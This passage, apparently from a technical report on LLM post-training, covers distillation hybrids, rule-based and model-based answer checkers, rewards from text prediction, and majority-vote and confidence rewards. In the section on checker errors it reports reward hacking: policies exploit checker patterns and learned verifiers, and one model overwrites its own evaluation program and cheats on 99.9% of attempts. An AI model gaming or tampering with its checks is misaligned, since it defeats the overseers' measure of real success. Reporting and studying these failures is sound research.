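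A simple model shows how distillation can first improve a student and then make it worse. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions and the teacher gets each one right 83% of the time, for a success rate of 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%. The student gets one right 99% of the time and the other 10%, so it succeeds about 10% of the time. If training repairs the weak decision before it damages the strong one, the student's success rate rises to about 0.99 × 0.83, or 82%. Further training lowers its accuracy on the strong decision to 83% as well, and its success rate falls to 69%. The distillation loss falls throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline. In this model, a student can overtake its teacher only if it starts out better than the teacher on at least one decision.

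The same erosion occurred in the experiments. Near the peak, successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavored lost two thirds of their probability within five updates. These losses were concentrated in tasks the teacher usually failed. Performance peaked at different times on different kinds of tasks, so no single stopping point preserved all the gains.

The team's remedy uses the outcome of each task. If the student succeeded with an action to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, the distillation loss excludes that action. A second term raises the student's probability for the action if it falls below 50%. For all other actions, the student continues to imitate the teacher.

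| Student and test | Teacher | Distillation, best point | Distillation, end | Preserving successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, household tasks | 80.0% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, online shopping | 34.1% | 44.0% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, science experiments | 42.4% | 44.4% | 41.3% | 55.9% |
| Gemma, household tasks | 68.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma, online shopping | 38.0% | 44.3% | 40.5% | 48.1% |
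| Gemma, science experiments | 61.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 61.7% |

The new method beat the teacher in every case, by 0.6 to 20 points. On the three Qwen tests, it also beat GRPO trained on the same task outcomes by an average of 5.5 points, so the teacher was still contributing. However, the students were small, and all three environments have reliable measures of task success. The method also protects actions that were part of a successful attempt but didn't help it succeed.

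### Letting success decide when to follow the teacher

Imitating a teacher can lower a student's success rate when the teacher prefers steps that the student can't follow through on reliably. Suppose a teacher easily solves a problem with algebra, but its student succeeds only 20% of the time with algebra and 60% of the time by trial and error. If the student uses algebra in 10% of its attempts and trial and error in the rest, it succeeds 56% of the time. If imitation raises algebra's share to 50%, the student's success rate drops to 40%.

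In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured how often a teacher's choice of token helps or hurts a student. They took 512 solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, found the token in each where the teacher and student disagreed most, and replaced it with the teacher's choice. The student then finished the solution from there. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%.

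Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation, weights each possible token by

teacher's probability × (student's success rate after this token − student's success rate before it)

Forward-KL distillation uses only the first factor. The second is the advantage under the student's policy, so in the example above it is negative for algebra until the student gets better at it. Measuring it directly would require new rollouts from every possible token, but Sabbaghi and colleagues proved that ordinary rollouts with one grade each give the right update on average. In a successful answer, the method reinforces each token in proportion to the teacher's probability divided by the student's, capped at 4, and lowers the probability of the alternatives the teacher favored. In a failed answer, it lowers the probability of the answer's tokens and raises that of the alternatives.

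They also analyzed a single small, exact update and found that forward-KL distillation can lower the student's success rate even if the teacher is better overall. Adding a reward for success to the distillation loss doesn't always prevent this. The advantage-weighted update never lowers the success rate in this setting, but the guarantee doesn't fully carry over to real training, which uses noisy estimates and changes weights that many tokens share.

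*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO and uses the teacher only to divide credit among the tokens of successful answers. Each token's weight is again the teacher's probability divided by the student's, with limits on extreme values. The method then divides all the weights in an answer by their geometric mean. For a two-token answer with ratios of 0.8 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.4, so the weights become 2 and 0.5. The first token gets more of the credit, although the teacher found both tokens less likely than the student did. Failed answers get the ordinary GRPO penalty.

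The table compares both methods with simpler ones. The AIME column comes from Sabbaghi and colleagues. The other columns come from the Distilled RL experiments and show averages over ten mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, ten tests | DeepSeek 1.5B, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 46.3% | 31.7% |
| Reverse-KL distillation | 32.6% | 56.0% | 35.3% |
| GRPO | 22.3% | 57.4% | 36.9% |
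| Distillation and GRPO added together | 25.0% | 56.4% | 36.5% |
| Success decides when to follow the teacher | 35.0% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Adding the two losses never beat using the better one alone, but the selective methods did. In the Distilled RL experiments, the DeepSeek student gained the most, and its teacher came from a different model family. The Qwen3-4B student practically matched its 8-billion-parameter teacher. However, the selective methods beat the best simple method by only 1.6 to 3.1 points, and on some other tests plain distillation or GRPO did as well or better.

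The two methods treat failed answers differently. When the Distilled RL team also applied the teacher's weights to failed answers, the Qwen3-4B student's average score fell by 8.8 points, because the tokens to which the teacher gave high probability then received the largest penalties. The advantage-weighted method also penalizes those tokens more, but it raises the probability of the teacher's alternatives too, which may be why it avoids a similar drop. Neither team tested the other's method.

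All these hybrids need a reliable way to check whether an answer succeeded. They make better use of a teacher in mathematics, coding and simulated tasks, where a program can do the checking, but they don't help with work that only a person or a judge model can grade.

### The supply of teachers

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. It can still train specialists from its own checkpoint and combine them, and the JustRL experiments suggest that a teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. But JustRL-1.5B was useful as a teacher only because it had gone through reinforcement learning, so this approach still depends on another source of rewards.

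The owners of the strongest models restrict other developers' use of them as teachers. On-policy distillation usually needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide. Outsiders can still collect the teacher's answers for offline distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The company said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. It called distillation in general a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models.

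In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported similar claims against operators linked to Alibaba. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes) describes a September 8 government advisory that accused six companies of extracting capabilities from American models. None of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese models.

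Anthropic also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the text that would teach a student model the most about how to solve a problem. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company said in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. That figure covers only extraction that Anthropic can detect.

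Some developers choose not to use rivals' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling them in 2023, accepting that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

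## Replacing learned scorers with automatic checkers and unlabelled text

The selective distillation methods depend on a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such a program supplies the whole reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on this method.

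### How a checker grades an answer

For a mathematics problem, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The checker extracts the contents of the box, converts them to a standard form and compares them with a stored answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the stored answer is 1/2, the conversion lets the checker accept 0.5, which a character-by-character comparison would reject.

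For a programming problem, the checker compiles the code the policy wrote, runs it on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A sorting function that wrongly drops duplicates passes a test on the list 3, 1, 2 but fails on 2, 2. If the test suite contains only the first list, the faulty function earns the full reward.

The policy writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts the complete proof.

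These rewards are useful because checking can be much easier than solving. To factor 8,051 by trial division, a person has to try 22 primes before reaching 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Checking against an answer key, though, is easy only because somebody has already solved the problem. A proof checker needs no key, so it can reward a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. Some tests for programs also need no key. For example, a test can confirm that a list is in order without sorting it. But the expected output of a tax calculator has to come from someone who knows the tax rules.

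### Why DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for leaving neural reward models out of reasoning training: they may be exploited, as described earlier, and retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the training process. DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

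A rule-based checker needs no retraining because it was not trained on an earlier policy's answers. Its grade depends only on the submitted answer and the stored one, so the same answer gets the same grade throughout training.

In the later general-purpose stage, DeepSeek kept the checkers for reasoning but still needed learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model graded only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model, trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, graded the reasoning as well. Because the model being trained had been mixing languages, another program rewarded it according to the share of its reasoning words that were in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

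### Right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted

A checker's rules stay the same during training, but its error rate can change because the policy's answers change. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers for mathematics. They compared the checkers' results with GPT-4o's verdicts, which had closely matched human judgments on 1,000 examples.

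When the checkers accepted an answer, they were right over 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of them. For example, a checker's rules may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the policy's answer or the answer key.

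Huang and colleagues also found that checkers rejected correct answers more often as the models writing the answers got stronger. Stronger models solve more problems whose answers are complicated to write down, which makes them harder for fixed rules to match. Checkers can therefore become less accurate as the policy improves, even though they have no training data that could go out of date.

A language model can recognize more ways of writing an answer, but it may also accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collected these error rates:

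| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model verifier, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on calibration problems | 39.2% | 2.0% |

A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. In one audit in the survey, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

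Tests for programs more often accept wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger test suite rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Using language models to write better tests is difficult, since 61.9% of the tests they wrote for repairs in the same study were defective and rejected the correct repair.

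Lean's kernel rejects invalid proofs, but it cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem its author had in mind. A theorem about every number both above 5 and below 3 is easy to prove, because no such number exists. An audit of five formal benchmarks reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them mechanically proven, including such empty statements and statements that nobody could prove.

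### Which errors damage training

The effect of random errors follows from a short calculation. A correct answer earns 1 unless the checker wrongly rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 minus the rate of wrong rejections. A wrong answer's expected reward is the rate of wrong acceptances. The difference between them is

J = 1 − wrong-acceptance rate − wrong-rejection rate

Subtracting the group's average reward removes any constant added to every reward, so J determines how strongly training favors correct answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the scale further. On MATH-500, J is 0.90 for the rules in the table and 0.50 for the language model. At J = 0 the verdicts give no information about correctness, and below 0 training favors wrong answers.

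Training can succeed with a small positive J. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. It learned nothing when 50% were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome. Wrong acceptances also do more damage than wrong rejections. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

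Checker errors that follow a pattern are much worse than random ones, because the policy can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues built a checker for arithmetic tasks that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct checker. Policies also learn to avoid wrong rejections. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy started answering in Chinese.

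Huang and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of rule-based and model-based checkers by consulting a language model only when the rules rejected an answer. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. When they fine-tuned the second checker to verify answers more accurately, the policy learned to exploit it, and the best checkpoint from that run averaged only 55.6%.

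Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty or garbled answers, while those that gave a verdict directly were much harder. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that reasoning made judges of open-ended answers harder to exploit. The task may explain the difference, since the verifiers only had to compare an answer with a reference.

The policy must also be unable to tamper with the checker. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

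Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used one. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped, but one explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward works.

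### Tasks that people have to build

Even a perfect checker gives a training signal only on problems that the policy solves some of the time but not always. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 checkable problems. Only about 25% of the problems still gave a training signal, because the model solved the rest either every time or never. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model stopped improving on the same problems after about 300 steps, while an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model had kept improving for more than 2,000.

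New problems need answers or tests before a program can check solutions to them. For one coding dataset, an automatic procedure produced usable tests for only 380,000 of 1.66 million generated questions. Programs can generate endless puzzles of a given type, but people have to design each type, and Lu and colleagues say it is hard to scale beyond a few hundred types. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to obtain as models reach or pass expert level.

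Agents that operate software need a working environment as well as a question. *UI-Mate* (2026) generates such tasks automatically and requires each checker to satisfy

reward(starting state) = 0 and reward(finished state) = 1

This catches only some mistakes. Suppose the task is to rename a report to "final.txt". A checker that only looks for a file with that name meets both conditions, but it also rewards an agent that creates an empty file called "final.txt". *UI-Mate* therefore has a separate stage that tests and repairs the checkers.

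Building more tasks seems to help. According to *CUA-Gym* (2026), in two projects that generate software-engineering tasks, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks and was still rising at tens of thousands. On such a curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tasks by the same factor.

Lu and colleagues made new tasks from text that no checker could grade, such as proofs from a mathematics forum and textbook explanations. GPT-5 removed an important passage from each text and wrote plausible but wrong alternatives. The policy had to pick the original passage from lettered options, so the checker only had to compare the chosen letter with the correct one. This produced over 700,000 tasks. The heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 70% of them correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

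That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among nine options would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers 85% of the time over 16 attempts. The results of further training are better evidence. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.3 points over 15 benchmarks with the new tasks, but lost 0.8 with the old problems alone. The smaller model gained 3.5 points in science with the new tasks and 0.1 without them. But GPT-5, which wrote the wrong options, was far stronger than either model. A developer training a frontier model would have no stronger model to write them.

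### Long attempts and work without a checkable answer

A single pass-or-fail verdict gives very little feedback on an attempt that takes hours, and it can reward a wrong method that happens to produce the right answer. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), coding agents trained on final test results took an average of 60 turns per attempt. The system had to filter out or resample 34.3% of groups because every attempt in the group got the same result.

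The alternative in that paper uses rubrics to grade the early part of each attempt. Agents trained this way resolved 57.8% of validation tasks, 3.5 points more than agents trained on final results, and training used about half as many tokens. However, the method brings back a judge, whose errors the policy may exploit. When the check is an experiment, such as training a new model, it can require too many resources to use as a direct reward.

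Much valuable work has no answer to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Training with checkers would probably widen such a gap, because it most directly improves models on tasks that have checkers. But Kapoor and colleagues didn't test what caused the gap, and open-ended work may also be harder for other reasons.

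Some reference answers, such as an explanation of a diagnosis, are too long or varied for rules to match. RLPR, a method Gupta and Joshi describe, rewards the policy according to the average probability it gives to the tokens of the reference answer. On general questions, this score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for rules. Somebody still has to write the references, and probability scores are too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference.

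### Rewards from ordinary text

Ordinary text can supply the reference answer, because every passage has a known continuation. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about what came next in a text before predicting it. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the actual next token and 0 otherwise. This requires no human labels, but a plausible prediction earns nothing if it differs from the original text. After "Electric force grows with charge", the text continued with "size", so a model that predicted "and" would get a reward of 0.

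The team started from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. They used a smaller model to find the tokens that were hard to predict. For each of these tokens, the policy generated eight attempts to predict it, each up to about 8,000 tokens long, so predicting one token could take about 64,000 tokens of generation. The main run had 1,000 steps with 256 token positions each, or about 2 million attempts.

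Accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8% when the model reasoned first. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the model improved from 68.9% to 71.1%. After further training with checkable problems, it still led the original model, 58.3% to 52.7%, though that test had only 200 questions. These results are for mathematical text, so they are limited evidence about text from the wider web.

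Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the 0-or-1 reward with a measure of how much the reasoning helped:

reward = log P(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log P₀(next token | text so far)

P is the current model's probability. P₀ is the probability from a slowly updated average of the model's past weights, which predicts the token without reasoning. If a chain of reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The policy writes its reasoning before it receives the token, so it cannot copy the answer.

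The reward, averaged over the tokens that could really come next, equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting text. It also can't overstate the benefit of reasoning. If two equally likely chains assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the next token, the average of their logarithms is −1.20. This is lower than the −0.69 for a model that averaged the two predictions and gave the token a probability of 0.5.

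The comparison model has to change during training, because a frozen one would become too different from the policy to be a fair comparison. However, it can't match the policy at every step, or the difference between them would shrink toward zero.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models of several sizes and gave them all the same post-training. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science tests. The 1.7-billion-parameter comparison model had ordinary pretraining on the same text.

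| Model | Without RLP | With RLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, before post-training | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| 1.7 billion, after | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| 12 billion, before post-training | 42.8% | 61.3% |
| 12 billion, after | 65.3% | 68.1% |

The 12-billion-parameter model's large early lead mostly disappeared after post-training, probably because post-training teaches many of the same habits. Its science scores, averaged over four sampled attempts, were then slightly lower with RLP (64.8%) than without it (66.9%). A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 60.7% to 65.0%, measured before post-training.

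RLP takes far more compute per token of text than ordinary pretraining. For each prediction, the team sampled 16 chains of up to 2,048 tokens, or up to 32,768 tokens in total, so they rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. Even so, training on 170 million tokens of text took as much compute as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still scored higher with RLP, averaging 43.4%, compared with 38.0% when the same compute went to extra pretraining. In another comparison at equal compute, RLP scored 42.9% and Dong and colleagues' method 35.7%.

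Predicting longer stretches could spread the compute used for reasoning over more text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the policy predict the next segment instead of a single token. But whatever the length, the reward measures how well the policy predicts what somebody wrote. If a web page repeats a common mistake, the policy gets a higher reward for predicting the mistake than for correcting it.

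## Using the model's own agreement and confidence as the reward

An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own output, whereas rewards from ordinary text depend on what an author wrote next. It measures either how well several answers to a question agree or how confident the model is in a single answer. It needs no answer key, annotator or second model, so it requires little beyond the rollouts. This approach relies on the assumption that a model is right more often when its answers agree or when it is confident.

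### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without showing them the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and a program finds the most common final answer, which then serves as the answer key:

reward = 1 if an answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

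GRPO trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers, and the vote is repeated the next time the question comes up. The table shows accuracy on each test before and after training on that test alone. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, MATH-500 has 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
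| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The trained models also outperformed the original models' votes. He and colleagues report that a single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 68.1% of the time, while the original model's most common answer among 1,024 was right 50.8% of the time. (They attribute these figures to AIME 2024, but the 68.1% matches the AMC result in the table.)

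Zuo and colleagues credit part of this success to "lucky hits", in which a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it differs from the most common answer, even though that answer is also wrong. Early in training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those a true answer key would have given. That is not much better than rejecting every answer, which would have given the correct reward about 87% of the time because the original model was right only 12.9% of the time.

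Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's eight answers are 7, 7, 12, 5, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The most common answer, 7, becomes the key. Five of the eight rewards are still correct, because 5, 9, 20, 31 and 44 are wrong and are marked wrong. But GRPO gives both 7s an advantage of +1.73 and all the other answers, including the right one, −0.58, so training on this question reinforces only the wrong answer 7.

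### Rewarding confidence

Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards work on any text because they use the policy's token probabilities. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a measure called self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO:

self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(uniform distribution ‖ policy's next-token distribution)

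The uniform distribution gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the divergence is 0 if the policy gives each token 50%, and 0.51 if it gives them 90% and 10%. An answer therefore scores well if the policy strongly favored a few tokens at each point, whether or not the answer is correct.

Other versions reward either the probability of the answer itself or low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

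### How training sharpens existing preferences

He and colleagues showed that voting rewards concentrate probability on the answer a model already favors, an effect they call sharpening. Their derivation uses the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Let p be the total probability of all answers that end in the most common result. Their reward is 1, so the formula multiplies their probability by e^(1/β). All other answers have a reward of 0, which leaves their total at 1 − p before rescaling. One fully optimized step therefore gives

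new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether or not it is right. If it is right, accuracy on the problem more than doubles, but if it is wrong and the right answer started at 0.35, the right answer falls to 0.04. Voting also compares only final answers, so a flawed solution that reaches the most common answer gains probability in the same proportion as a sound one.

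He et al. proved that if training continues, the probability p of the model's most common answer approaches 1 at a geometric rate. Their theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update meaningfully raises its probability. Actual updates go only part of the way to the optimum, which slows convergence but doesn't change the limit. They checked the assumptions by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per step. On each problem, the most common answer stayed the same. Its share started between 7% and 15% and rose to over 98% in 50 steps.

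The assumption that a model's favorite answer to a problem stays the same is less secure when the model trains on many problems. Training on one problem changes weights that the model also uses for the others, so its favorite answers to those can change. This may be how the models in Zuo and colleagues' experiments did better than their original votes. The theorem covers only voting, but He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for most of the confidence rewards.

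### Errors that more votes cannot fix

The most common answer in a sample can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a less probable answer happened to come up most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows, but that more votes do not correct the error when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

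Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote then picks the wrong answer 27% of the time with 9 samples, but only 5% of the time with 65. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, the vote picks the wrong one 73% of the time with 9 samples and 95% of the time with 65, so extra samples make the answer key worse.

A model's answers alone generally aren't enough to determine whether the answer it strongly favors is correct. Wang and colleagues therefore address only the sampling error, by making updates more cautious when the vote among the model's answers is split. Their method matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

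Other proposals use the votes differently. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards useful information about less common answers, which may include the right one on hard problems. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a common answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Both still rely on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the votes. The tool adds outside information, so it can correct a popular wrong answer.

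### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using votes among eight of the model's own answers to each problem as the reward. On three competition tests, the model initially matched or beat a copy trained on the true answers. Later, its voting reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The same pattern occurs when a policy overoptimizes a reward model.

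The team varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per update, the KL penalty and the number of votes. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, though at very different times. More votes reduce sampling error, but here they also led to earlier collapse. Runs with 32 votes collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

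The type of failure depended on the reward:

| Reward | How it scores an answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if it matches the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average divergence from the uniform distribution | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of all its token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Log-probability | Average log-probability of its tokens | Repetitive text |
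| Low entropy | Negative average entropy | Repetitive text |

Multiplying token probabilities favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length, but the policy can then raise its average by repeating text to which it assigns high probability.

Confidence rewards failed faster on programming problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), answers became more repetitive and shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under ordinary GRPO. The models' self-certainty rose throughout, but they didn't get better at solving problems.

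To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token. After 100 passes over each problem, two answers had changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the result it already favored.

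### Training on a few test questions

The collapse didn't occur when the training set was small. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to a decline. When they repeated the runs on the smaller sets with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

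They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behavior on those problems without altering its general policy. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was only 0.057, about half the divergence with 512 problems. GRPO may also help, because a group whose rewards are all equal provides no learning signal. The model's answers to the 32 problems can soon agree, and those problems then have little further effect on training.

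Test-time training fits these conditions because a test often has only a few dozen questions. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy on that test and AIME 2024 without collapse. A developer could use this method on a small batch of difficult questions that nobody has answered. Whether it helps depends on what the model already knows. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

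Training a model on wrong answers can also improve its performance on other problems. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After the first 100 steps, the answer chosen by vote was wrong for every problem, but accuracy still rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. In a smaller experiment, they trained on single problems for which the most confident answer was usually wrong, and the model began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

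These gains can't come from learning the right answers to the training problems. He and colleagues attribute them to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps on any problem where its favorite answer is already right. If so, the method makes better use of the model's existing knowledge but doesn't correct the wrong answers it trains the model on.

### Collapse as a forecast

A model that collapses late under voting rewards may be a good candidate for ordinary reinforcement learning. He and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with voting rewards and recorded when each collapsed, meaning the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the true ones. By then, nearly every answer must match the vote and be wrong. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from reinforcement learning with true answers.

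The seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, under settings chosen to make collapse come quickly. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers. He et al. write that the forecast needs no answer key, but their definition of the collapse step requires comparing the rewards with true answers. Seven models are also too few to establish how reliable the forecast is.

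Larger models didn't stay stable for longer during training. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models reached higher scores, but in much shorter training runs on small test sets.

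### Random rewards

The early successes of intrinsic rewards are hard to interpret because some models improve with almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with GRPO.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
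| The most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards are unrelated to an answer's quality, and their advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training on them to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction. If that fraction is 20%, a token that starts at 5% reaches the limit at 6%. Above 6%, negative rewards still lower the token's probability, but positive rewards no longer raise it. A token that starts at 85% can never reach its limit, which would be 102%. On average, random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that are already common.

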